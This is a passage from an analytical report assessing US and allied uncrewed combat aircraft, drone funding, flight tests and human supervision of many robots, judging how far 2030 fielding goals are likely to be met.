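Only $1 billion of this was in the ordinary defence budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by simple majority. Reconciliation would have given DAWG up to five years to commit the money, but it was risky because Congress would have to pass a separate bill. By August, none of the three congressional committees that had produced defence bills had included the reconciliation money, and Defense One's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's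 FY27 budget* (2026) put DAWG at the top of its list of programmes with the most to lose.

DAWG's director, Lieutenant General Steven Marks, told a conference that he did not know how much funding he would get and feared losing momentum, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026). He also described a special forces group that was using six to eight uncrewed systems, each requiring different skills, and wanted just one or two standard systems. More money for drones could make that problem worse if each new type came with its own controls and training course.

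By early December, Congress seemed unlikely to fund most of the request. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* lists $1 billion for DAWG, less than 2% of the request. *Defense, 2027*, the bill summary from Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee, lists an "additional" $3 billion. If that comes on top of the $1 billion already in the base request, DAWG would get $4 billion, or about 7% of what the administration wanted. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reports that reconciliation appears to have reached a dead end, with no agreement on total spending and a government shutdown deadline on 11 December. Democrats, who will control both chambers from January, have no reason to revive it.

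Even $1 billion would be more than four times DAWG's 2026 budget, and about as much as Replicator planned to spend in two years. The group could still field a useful number of machines by 2030, but a forecast of quantities based on the $54.6 billion would have been too high by a factor of at least ten. The same bill was also meant to provide start-up money for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that this money is also in doubt.

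### Orders for Collaborative Combat Aircraft

On 17 June 2026, the Air Force awarded production contracts for its uncrewed jets to General Atomics, for the FQ-42, and Anduril, for the FQ-44. The awards came four months ahead of schedule, which is unusual for a major aircraft. The jets will not necessarily reach squadrons early, because awarding the contracts is only one step in the schedule.

Official statements about quantity differ in the number of aircraft, the date and whether the aircraft will be ordered or delivered by then. In April 2024, the then Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, told Congress to expect more than 100 aircraft "on order or delivered". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward ‘Scale’* gives 2029 as the date for that goal. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025)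 describes a plan to order more than 100 over five years. The contract announcement, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, refers to procuring more than 150 "combat capable" jets by the end of the decade. The programme's head, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, went further on the same day, telling reporters that the Air Force had to deliver at least 150 by then, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones*. In September, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink set a target of at least 500 in service by 2032, according to Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026), an article for investors.

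| Statement | Source | Number | Promised state | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Air & Space Forces Magazine | over 100 | on order or delivered | 2029 |
| November 2025 | Congressional Research Service | over 100 | ordered | over five years |
| June 2026 | U.S. Air Force | over 150 | procured, combat-capable | end of the decade |
| June 2026 | DefenseScoop | at least 150 | delivered | end of the decade |
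| September 2026 | Primary Ignition | at least 500 | in service | 2032 |

An order signed in December 2030 could satisfy a promise to "procure" aircraft. Helfrich's "deliver" is the firmer promise and the better one to test. An aircraft can be "combat capable" before any squadron has fielded it. Progress towards the September target could be miscounted, because a Turkish report, DonanımHaber's *ABD, 2032’ye kadar 500 otonom savaş uçağı işletecek*, lists a separate goal of 500 uncrewed aircraft of another type, known as MMA, by the same year. A later claim that the Air Force has "500 autonomous aircraft" might add the two types together.

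The required production rate is simple to work out. From the contract date to the end of 2030 is about 54.5 months:

150 ÷ 54.5 ≈ 2.8 aircraft a month

If deliveries begin a year after the contract, 42.5 months remain until the end of 2030, and the average rate needed to produce 150 aircraft rises to 3.5 a month. If "the end of the decade" means the end of 2029, the factories would need to average 3.5 a month from the contract date, or 4.9 with the year's delay. Because factories start slowly, their later output would have to exceed these averages. If output rose steadily from zero in June 2027, it would have to reach about seven a month by the end of 2030 to produce 150 aircraft.

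Two manufacturers could plausibly achieve that, but going from 150 aircraft at the end of 2030 to 500 at the end of 2032 would be much harder. It would take 350 more aircraft in 24 months, or 14.6 a month, slightly more than the 13 a month Lockheed Martin planned for full-rate F-35 production. The uncrewed jets are easier to build, and the Air Force could add factories or suppliers, but it has not yet ordered the expansion that the 2032 target depends on.

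Helfrich said the first production order would follow as soon as Congress approved the fiscal 2027 budget. According to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), the risk has risen of a year-long stopgap budget, which would normally prevent new production from starting. If the first order slips to October 2027 and deliveries begin a year later, the factories would have 27 months and would need to average 5.6 aircraft a month. This is a pessimistic case, because both companies began manufacturing before the order and Congress could grant an exemption.

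The price is also uncertain. Published estimates run from $5 million to $30 million per aircraft, and Helfrich says the programme is coming in below the top figure, which is about a third of the price of an F-35. The Air Force asked for $996.5 million to begin buying in fiscal 2027. The June contracts cover three production lots, so reaching 150 aircraft requires an average of 50 per lot. The request would pay for 50 only if each cost about $20 million. At $30 million it would buy 33, and the later lots would have to be larger. Primary Ignition cites a trade estimate of $8.9 billion for development and production together, which would come to $59 million for each of the first 150 aircraft.

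The software may arrive later than the jets. The Air Force buys mission autonomy software separately, and it ordered the aircraft before settling which software will fly them in combat. Three companies are competing to be the main supplier for this first batch, and the Air Force is due to choose one by summer 2027. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software provides a combat capability that meets its users' needs, which is a sensible protection for the buyer.

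Deliveries have begun on a small scale. General Atomics delivered its first FQ-42 on 18 September 2026, according to Defense Daily's *General Atomics Delivers FQ-42 CCA To Creech AFB For Flight Testing*. The aircraft went to test and evaluation units in Nevada, so it is not yet a fielded capability.

### Naval and army programmes

The Navy began work on robotic systems before the Air Force but has achieved less. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), the public version of a secret audit from March 2025, found that the Navy had researched such systems for several decades with limited success in turning them into programmes. Changes of leadership interrupted reform, and robotic vessels competed for money with the ships, submarines and carriers that dominate the Navy's budget. GAO's auditors interviewed more than 200 officials, so their findings are better evidence than one contractor's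 complaint, but they are somewhat dated because the Navy put these systems under a single acquisition executive later in 2025.

The Navy wanted the first Orca, a very large uncrewed submarine that Boeing builds, by December 2020 and all five by the end of 2022. In a 2022 audit, GAO found the project at least three years late and at least $242 million, or 64%, over its original cost estimate. Boeing delivered a first test vessel in December 2023. GAO later attributed these problems partly to the decision to fix detailed requirements at the start, which made it hard to adapt the submarine as technology and needs changed.

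The medium uncrewed surface vessel is harder to follow because the project keeps changing. In 2020, the Navy ordered one prototype from L3Harris, with options for eight more. In 2025, it asked industry for a family of modular attack craft to replace its separate medium and large designs, yet GAO's July 2026 assessment still includes a medium vessel. A forecast that "the medium vessel" will arrive by 2030 therefore needs to specify the design and the number of ships. Money may not be the main obstacle, since Defense One lists uncrewed surface vessels among the programmes that stand to gain from Congress's changes to the 2027 budget.

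The MQ-25 is an uncrewed, carrier-based aircraft that will refuel fighters. The Navy originally planned a carrier drone that would scout and strike inside defended areas, but settled for a tanker. Some analysts attribute the change to cultural resistance, although Hicks and Sherman allow that it may have been wise. When Boeing won the contract in 2018, the Navy expected initial operational capability in 2024. GAO's July 2026 assessment still lists the aircraft among programmes in development or early production. It may well be in service by 2030, and refuelling would extend the range of crewed fighters. But a tanker that follows a planned route and passes fuel to a pilot is a much easier teammate to build than the aircraft the Navy first wanted.

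The US Army chose to start smaller, planning to equip a first human-machine platoon (a few dozen soldiers with ground robots and drones) in fiscal 2027. It asked for $33 million in its 2025 budget to begin the work. Fiscal 2027 ends on 30 September 2027, less than ten months away. Equipping a single platoon would show that the Army can get the equipment to soldiers, but not that it can supply and repair it across a brigade.

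In 2025, during the reorganisation that ended the Booker, the Army also cancelled the Robotic Combat Vehicle, which had once seemed the most likely vehicle to fill such units. It was to be a light armoured robot that scouted ahead of crewed vehicles, and the Army had planned to equip a first unit in fiscal 2028. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll argued that a vehicle costing millions made little sense if a drone costing less than $1,000 could destroy it. Better autonomy would not have saved the vehicle, because he objected to its cost. Any ground robot that the Army buys before 2030 will have to be cheaper or harder to hit.

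### Two decades of predictive maintenance

A December 2022 GAO audit found that the US military services had made limited progress on predictive maintenance, although the Pentagon had pursued it since 2002 and required it by policy since 2007. The services did not consistently track results, so GAO could not say how much money or downtime existing projects had saved. The experts who thought supply and maintenance would bring some of the quickest gains nevertheless had a good technical argument. An engine sensor collects data every time the engine runs, mistakes seldom kill anyone, and airlines already use such systems.

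Progress has been slow mainly because many older vehicles lack the necessary sensors, and because mechanics need both the spare part and the authority to replace something that still works. If the supply system issues a new pump only after the old one breaks, nobody has a reason to act on a warning, even if better AI makes it more accurate. Some units already use predictive maintenance, so an assessor should ask how many fleets will use it routinely by 2030 and whether their aircraft and vehicles will be ready more often than before.

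### Dated plans in other countries

Other governments have made promises too, but few publish enough information to check them. The table gives the plans as governments or manufacturers have announced them.

| Country | Announced plan | How checkable |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Uncrewed aircraft that work with crewed ones to be an integral part of the Royal Air Force by 2030; StormShroud, a small jamming drone, entered service in 2025 | Fairly good: the National Audit Office and parliamentary committees publish reviews, but the 2030 goal has no number |
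| Australia | Six operational MQ-28 Ghost Bat jets, ordered in December 2025, with service planned for 2028 | Good: a small, definite order and a national auditor, although the defence department withholds some dates |
| Germany | Airbus has offered the air force an uncrewed jet, based on the American Valkyrie, for service in 2029 | Good for orders: parliament's budget committee must approve contracts above €25 million |
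| Turkey | Baykar, the manufacturer, planned first deliveries of its Kızılelma jet in 2026 | Weak: most dates and quantities come from the company or the government's procurement agency |
| China | General military modernisation goals for 2027 and 2035, with no public delivery schedule for uncrewed jets | Poor: outsiders rely on parades, satellite images, state media and foreign intelligence |

Australia's plan is the easiest to assess because it names a type, a quantity and a year. Britain could most easily declare its plan a success, since a few jamming drones could count as an integral part of the air force. The German date is a company's offer without an order, which is weaker evidence than anything in the American record. Turkey may be ahead of Australia, Britain and Germany in building aircraft, but a company that wants export customers has an incentive to announce early.

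China's programmes are the hardest to assess. China showed several uncrewed combat aircraft in its September 2025 parade, which suggests a broad effort, but an aircraft on a trailer may be a mock-up, a prototype or one of many already built. An assessor could decide in advance what would count as evidence of fielding, such as satellite images of at least 12 aircraft of one type at an operational base. Countries that disclose more also look worse in comparisons. The United States publishes its delays every year, while a Chinese programme might slip by five years without any public record of it.

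### How far an order can be trusted

The absence of an order is often stronger evidence about fielding by 2030 than an order is. A jet, ship or armoured vehicle that no government has ordered by about the end of 2028 is very unlikely to be with trained units two years later, because factories need time to build it and crews need time to learn it. Cheap drones and software are exceptions, as LUCAS shows. An order does not guarantee delivery, since a late budget, a failed test or a new minister can still disrupt it. A budget request is weaker evidence than an order, because Congress can cut it to a few per cent of the original amount.

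A force can also field a capability and then give it up. An American airborne battalion had a specialised drone mission based on lessons from Ukraine, but was due to return to ordinary infantry work after an exercise in Germany in September 2026. *Lawmakers with ‘deep concerns’ press Army leadership* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that members of Congress from both parties objected. A count of such units would have included the battalion in August but not in October. Forecasts for 2030 should therefore be about whether a capability is in service on a particular day, not whether it ever entered service.

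Purchase records contain very little evidence of whether people and machines work well together. The Air Force's notional figure of 1,000 Collaborative Combat Aircraft came from a 2023 planning assumption of two for each of about 500 advanced fighters. Nobody had measured how many a pilot could direct in combat. If the right number turns out to be one, the Air Force will have ordered too many aircraft or will need more people to control them, and if it is four, the fleet may be too small. The software contracts are the most relevant records, because the fee depends partly on what operators think of the product. If the Air Force published how much of that fee each company earned, the public would have a rare indication of whether pilots found the machines useful.

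## Flight tests and exercises with uncrewed combat aircraft

Flight tests come closer than purchase records to showing whether a pilot and an uncrewed jet can work together, but nearly all of them simulate part of the fight, usually the enemy. By early December 2026, both of the US Air Force's new uncrewed jets had fired a missile, and an F-22 pilot had directed one of them in the air. The first exercise to combine these elements was just starting.

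### An AI-flown F-16

AI controlled a fighter in mock combat before either of the new jets first flew. In 2023, DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, and the Air Force's test pilot school let machine-learning software fly the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, in dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes 21 test flights, over which engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The AI began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots in the X-62A could disconnect the AI but never had to during the dogfights.

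According to TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’*, the Air Force later disclosed that the two jets had exchanged data throughout, so the AI did not have to find its opponent unaided, as it would in a war. Tests in April 2026 removed some of this help. The X-62A carried an infrared pod, which detects aircraft by their heat, and the AI used the pod's live data to fly 27 intercepts of a real T-38 trainer over eight flights. An intercept only involves manoeuvring into position, and a T-38 is a much easier target than a modern fighter. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler, 2026) also mentions parallel tests of rules that stop the AI from breaking limits set by its users.

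The X-62A flights are good evidence about autonomy but weak evidence about teaming, because the people aboard were there to take over if something went wrong and did not share the task with the AI.

### First flights and stand-ins

General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew on 27 August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A on 31 October. (The Y marks a prototype, and production jets drop it.) Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril’s CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously* explains that General Atomics had people fly its jet from a ground station at first, to avoid unnecessary risk and collect data quickly. Anduril used software to fly its jet from the first day, while an operator watched and could order actions with a button. Neither flight involved a pilot in another aircraft.

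The Air Force and its contractors used older uncrewed aircraft as stand-ins in teaming tests. In a 2025 test in Florida, the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyries in simulated air combat, according to Airforce Technology's *USAF F-16, F-15 pilots in human-machine teaming demo*. AviationPros' *GA-ASI and USAF Conduct Advanced Manned-Unmanned Teaming Demonstration* describes another test, in which an F-35 pilot in a parked jet used a tablet to send orders by satellite to an airborne MQ-20 Avenger. This was a fair test of the radio link, but it did not show whether a pilot could control the Avenger while also flying a fighter.

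An F-22 pilot did the same in flight over Nevada on 21 October 2025, again with a tablet and an MQ-20. Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) calls this a first for the programme. The two types flew together again in February 2026. Air Force Times' *F-22 Raptor, MQ-20 drone complete manned-unmanned flight exercise* (2026), which relies on a General Atomics press release, reports that the F-22 pilot told the MQ-20 to fly to set points, hold patrol patterns and carry out simulated attacks on airborne threats.

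The US Navy mixed real and simulated aircraft in a trial off California on 11 December 2025. Southern Maryland News Net reports that two BQM-177As, which the Navy normally uses as flying targets, flew with Shield AI's Hivemind software on board. A virtual F/A-18 led them and ordered them to defend patrol areas. Two simulated enemy aircraft then tried to enter, and the BQM-177As responded as ordered. The method is cheap, and testers can repeat the same attack many times. But a simulated enemy gives a real sensor nothing to detect, so the trial showed how the aircraft reacted to an intruder but not whether they could find one.

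### How an order becomes a manoeuvre

In most of these tests, the person gave a broad order, a data link carried it to the jet as a short coded message, and mission autonomy chose the manoeuvres. Mission autonomy passes the manoeuvres to a second layer of software, the flight autonomy, which moves the control surfaces and throttle and blocks anything that would endanger the aircraft.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* explains why the Air Force separates flight autonomy from mission autonomy. Flight autonomy is specific to each aircraft, and a fault in it can cause a crash. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, whose Experimental Operations Unit is working out how to use the jets, calls mission autonomy "essentially the pilot in the seat". The government-owned Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) standardizes how the two layers exchange data,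 so any company's mission software should be able to fly any compliant jet.

The Air Force announced the first results on 12 February 2026. Collins Aerospace's Sidekick mission software had flown the YFQ-42A while a person on the ground sent it commands for more than four hours, Air Force Times reported. On 24 February, a YFQ-44A flew a series of test manoeuvres under Hivemind, switched in mid-air to Anduril's own Lattice software and repeated them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*.

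The switch is good evidence that the interface works, but it does not show which software fights better, because nobody has published scores and the manoeuvres were elementary. Jensen compared the software at that stage to a student pilot who has to show they can stay in their airspace and avoid other aircraft.

Interchangeable software also creates a problem for the pilot. Jensen said that the competing systems differ and that some are better than others, so a pilot who has learned how an uncrewed jet behaves under Sidekick would have to learn again under Hivemind. Updates could have a similar effect. Shield AI hopes that the Air Force will one day fly a sortie, change the software overnight and fly again the next day, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. Jensen wants pilots to be able to debrief the software after each flight by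 asking a language model why the jet did what it did. That tool is still in development and will also need testing, since a language model can give a convincing but false explanation.

If the link fails, the jet can keep flying under its preloaded rules, because both layers of software run on board. The hardest case is when the link drops just after the pilot authorises a shot. The pilot can no longer cancel it, so someone must decide beforehand how long the authorisation lasts. In *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (U.S. Air Force, 2026), officials promise that a human operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times", which, taken literally, is impossible when the link is broken.

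### The crash of 6 April 2026

A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software, the Air Force's technical authorities approved the changes, and flights resumed on 21 May.

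The company's president, David Alexander, gave more detail in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026). General Atomics' standard autopilot has flown close to 700,000 sorties, but on slow, long-endurance drones that do not manoeuvre hard. The YFQ-42A needed a new autopilot that could make tight turns without overstressing the airframe, and the new one had made only about 43 flights. It uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to calculate the control settings that should produce a desired movement. If the model has the wrong weight or balance point, the settings will be wrong too. Weight and balance also change during a flight as the jet burns fuel and releases weapons, so such an error matters after take-off too.

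One loss in about 43 flights is too little data to estimate how safe the jet was. If every flight carried the same risk, the result would be consistent with a true loss rate from about one in 1,700 flights to one in eight. The repair has also changed the rate since then. Commanders can accept losing an attritable jet to an enemy missile more easily than losing it on the runway, where the loss achieves nothing.

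The company said the error was in the autopilot, which belongs to the layer that A-GRA leaves to the aircraft's manufacturer. The YFQ-42A's flight software was therefore not settled, although supporters of the standard had argued a few weeks earlier that companies could update mission software freely because the flight software underneath already was. The short grounding suggests that the fault was easy to fix, although Alexander also said that the customer wanted the company to move quickly.

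### Exercises with operational crews

In the first half of 2026, the Experimental Operations Unit took over some of the flying from the engineers. The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes an exercise at Edwards Air Force Base in California in which operational airmen, rather than engineers or test pilots, prepared and controlled the YFQ-44A on every sortie. Test pilots are unusually skilled and know the aircraft's weaknesses, so results from ordinary operators better indicate what a squadron could do.

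In July the unit moved to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada for several days to practise operating from dispersed bases. It flew real sorties, and ground crews refuelled, loaded and relaunched the jets. Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026) reports that the AIM-120 air-to-air missiles were inert and the combat scenarios were simulated. The jets flew in the same airspace as crewed aircraft. In MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*, Jensen said he wanted to learn from operating the jets outside a traditional test environment. The Creech exercise is therefore most relevant to fielding, since a jet that needs a large ground crew and special equipment is hard to use from a small airstrip. The Air Force has not published how many people each jet needed or how quickly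 they turned it around.

Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet developed in Australia, had already flown in a much larger exercise, the multinational Valiant Shield in the Pacific, between 22 June and 1 July 2026. According to AVweb (2026), it flew alongside F-35s, F-15EXs, early-warning aircraft and electronic-attack jets, among others. Pacific Air Forces had said beforehand, in *MQ-28 Ghost Bat to Join Allied Forces in Exercise Valiant Shield 2026* (2026), that the MQ-28 would fly both defensive and offensive missions against other aircraft, with a human in the loop for all critical decisions. Boeing's account afterwards mostly covered what the Americans had learned about deploying and maintaining the jet. It did not identify any mission that the crewed fighters performed better because of the MQ-28.

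### Missile firings

Turkey and Australia were the first to fire air-to-air missiles from uncrewed combat jets, and both hit their targets, though these were drones that did not fight back. In late November 2025, Turkey's Kızılelma shot down a jet-powered target drone with a radar-guided missile. Australia's test the following month involved more teamwork. The crew of an F/A-18F found and tracked a target drone, the aircraft shared the data, and an operator aboard an E-7A radar aircraft authorised an MQ-28 to destroy it with an AIM-120. The people aboard the two crewed aircraft and the MQ-28's software depended on one another's actions, which satisfies the RUSI definition of teaming.

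The American firings came later and used targets that existed only as data. In July 2026, a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. An Air Force spokesperson told Stassis (2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*) that the missile was inert, which presumably means it had a working motor but no explosive warhead. Before the shot, the testers had the jet carry inert missiles to check how it handled, then confirmed that the aircraft and the weapon exchanged data correctly.

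The Air Force's release on the July shot contains two statements that seem to conflict. It says the jets "will not autonomously employ weapons", but it also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most important weapons programmes, as saying that they can carry out the firing sequence autonomously within limits set by a pilot. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026) suggests how both can be true. Software worked out the approach to the target, a supervisor on the ground gave the order to fire, and the software then performed the release. The supervisor made a single yes-or-no decision, and its quality would depend on what the screen showed. Because the target was digital, the supervisor could not have mistaken a friendly aircraft for an enemy.

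The YFQ-42A's first shot, which the Air Force announced on 30 November, was also an AIM-120 aimed at a digital target, but it was fired from an internal weapons bay. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, points out that no other jet of this kind had done this, and that carrying missiles inside keeps the aircraft harder to see on radar. The YFQ-44A can only carry its weapons under its wings. The internal bay is an advantage for the YFQ-42A, but the shot adds no evidence about how the aircraft works with a pilot.

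### An F-22 pilot and one uncrewed jet

The closest American test so far to the arrangement the Air Force intends took place in early or mid-October 2026. While flying an F-22, a pilot sent broad tactical orders to a single airborne YFQ-44A, and the uncrewed jet's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, ExecutiveGov reports. The Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres or tasks the YFQ-44A performed, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many orders the pilot gave or how complicated the simulated combat was.

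Shield AI later said that Hivemind had flown the YFQ-44A that day. Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says* reports a second test on 26 October, within three weeks of the first, in which several uncrewed jets flew in formation and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. Shield AI announced this test only in November and did not specify how many jets took part or of which type. The first test had a pilot in the air with a single uncrewed jet, but the company announced no role for an airborne pilot in the second.

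The public learns about these flights mostly from the Air Force and the companies that sell the jets and software, and they announce successes. The April crash became public partly because a lost aircraft is hard to hide. A flight in which the software misread an order, or the pilot gave up and sent the uncrewed jet home, could easily go unreported. An assessor should therefore treat each announcement as proof that something worked at least once, not as an estimate of how often it works.

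### Emerald Flag

La Opinión's *Estados Unidos pondrá a prueba sus drones de combate autónomos* (2026) describes the Air Force's plan to fly both types of uncrewed jet in one force with F-16s, F-22s and F-35s in December 2026 at Emerald Flag, an exercise run from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The uncrewed jets would look for threats in the air and share what they found with the fighters. The force would then have to agree on where each threat was and whether it was a valid target, and a pilot or another authorised operator would assign the attack to a crewed or uncrewed aircraft. The Air Force has tested most of these steps separately, but when they run together, a late message or two conflicting radar tracks early on can disrupt every later step.

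Two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew from Creech to Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida for the exercise, according to flight-tracking data in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026). An Air Force spokesperson confirmed on 3 December that the jets had left. UA.News' *US Air Force drones head to first large-scale exercise in Florida* puts the distance at about 1,785 miles and notes that the jets cannot refuel in the air, so their range is at least that long if they made no stop. The Air Force had published no results from the exercise by 5 December.

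Even a complete success would be limited evidence, because the exercise includes simulated threats and has focused mainly on networks and command systems since 2020. A partial failure might be more informative if the Air Force described it. For example, if engineers learned that pilots received tracks too late to use them, they would know what to fix before squadrons get the jets.

### The distance to combat

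| Test | Uncrewed aircraft in flight | Who directed them | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, 2025 | two for each fighter | F-16C and F-15E pilots in flight | simulated |
| Australia, December 2025 | one | crew of an E-7A in flight | real target drone |
| US Navy, December 2025 | two | virtual F/A-18 | two simulated aircraft |
| YFQ-44A missile shot, July 2026 | one | operator on the ground | digital target |
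| F-22 and YFQ-44A, October 2026 | one | F-22 pilot in flight | simulated |
| Hivemind formation, 26 October 2026 | several, number undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed |

None of these accounts describes jamming, which is worst close to the enemy and far from the pilot, where the uncrewed jet is most useful. A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. If a fighter stays 60 kilometres behind its uncrewed jet and an enemy jammer of equal power is 20 kilometres in front of the jet, the jammer's signal reaches the jet (60 ÷ 20)² = 9 times as strongly as the pilot's. Directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency can offset much of that disadvantage, but a ground jammer can also be far more powerful than a fighter's radio. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* lists electronic interference and interrupted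 communications among the conditions that the Air Force still has to test.

A live opponent would be harder still to reproduce, because a digital target cannot surprise anyone in a way its programmers did not anticipate. An enemy pilot can turn away at the edge of missile range, release decoys or switch off the radar, and may learn to predict the software after several fights. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, AI now routinely flies mock dogfights at close range, and combat beyond visual range is the next step. Such combat, for which the Air Force is arming these jets with AIM-120s, is a different kind of problem because each side has only partial information about the other and may have to fire before it is certain what the target is.

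The pilot's workload may be the hardest part to judge from outside. According to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* (2026), a General Atomics vice president has admitted that managing a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons is very hard. The February test used a newer interface partly for that reason. A better display lets the pilot give each order faster, but it does not reduce the number of things the pilot has to think about. An Air Force general has warned that pilots risk being overwhelmed by data when they control these jets, and Trevithick and Altman list this among the problems the service still has to solve. The 2025 Florida test shows that a pilot can direct two uncrewed aircraft in a simulated fight. Neither that test nor the F-22 flight came with published figures on how long the pilots spent looking at the uncrewed jets' displays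 or what they missed while doing so.

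## Field trials of one person supervising many machines

Many plans for 2030 assume that one person can direct a dozen machines, or even a hundred. In the Air Force's October 2026 test, the F-22 pilot directed one machine. Trials with small drones and ground robots have given one person many more. In the best-documented trial, one commander sent out about a hundred vehicles, some of them simulated. How many machines a soldier could direct in a fight depends largely on how often the machines need help.

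### The fan-out formula

Researchers estimate fan-out from two times. The neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while nobody attends to it. The interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again. The formula given by Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, is equivalent to:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

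While one robot works alone, the operator can help others in turn. Suppose a scouting drone can fly by itself for 90 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. During those 90 seconds, the operator could help 90 ÷ 15 = 6 other drones, so one person could handle 7 in total. If jamming means that each drone needs help after 30 seconds, the total falls to 3.

Seven drones would keep the operator constantly busy, since seven 15-second interventions fill the 105-second cycle. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse when busy more than 70% of the time. By that threshold, the operator could handle four drones (60 seconds of work in every 105, or 57%) but not five (75 seconds, or 71%).

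Cummings and Mitchell also add the time a machine spends waiting for help, either because the operator is busy with another machine or because the operator has not noticed the problem:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

| Situation | Time alone | Attention | Waiting | Machines per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good conditions | 90 s | 15 s | none | 7 |
| Jamming | 30 s | 15 s | none | 3 |
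| Each drone waits for help | 90 s | 15 s | 15 s | 4 |
| Jamming and waiting | 30 s | 15 s | 15 s | 2 |

To measure the waiting, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. Including the waits cut the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The reduction was 36% even with the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Problems that the operator had not noticed caused 63% of the waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. People struggled most with a version that suggested ways to avoid busy periods later, because they kept adjusting the schedule and lost track of the aircraft. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

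The number of machines one person can supervise, or fan-out, also depends on the operator's trust in them. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can manage alone from how long the operator thinks it can. In the study, the two most common formulas overestimated fan-out, and the error grew with the gap between the operator's estimate and the robot's ability. In the example above, an operator who distrusts the drones and checks each one after 45 seconds can handle only four, although the drones can manage alone long enough for one person to handle seven.

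A high fan-out can also be misleading. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can lengthen a robot's neglect time just by slowing the robot down. A force that asks manufacturers for many machines per operator should therefore also specify how fast the machines must do the job.

### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

The most detailed field study comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme that held six exercises at US Army urban training sites. In *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), one of its teams describes the ambition as moving from one soldier per machine to one for 150 or more. Another team, led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN, measured its commanders' workload at the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Adams, Hamell and Walker report the results in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) and conclude that one person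 can.

The robots were small commercial drones and ground vehicles costing roughly $750 to $3,900 each. The commander stood in a building out of sight of the robots and wore a virtual reality headset that showed a model of the town. The commander chose a tactic, such as surveying the outside of a building, and software picked suitable vehicles and planned their routes. Julie Adams, a roboticist who led the workload research, compared this to a quarterback choosing plays, according to Oregon State University. Printed tags represented civilians, enemies and bombs, and some tags could disable a robot that came too close.

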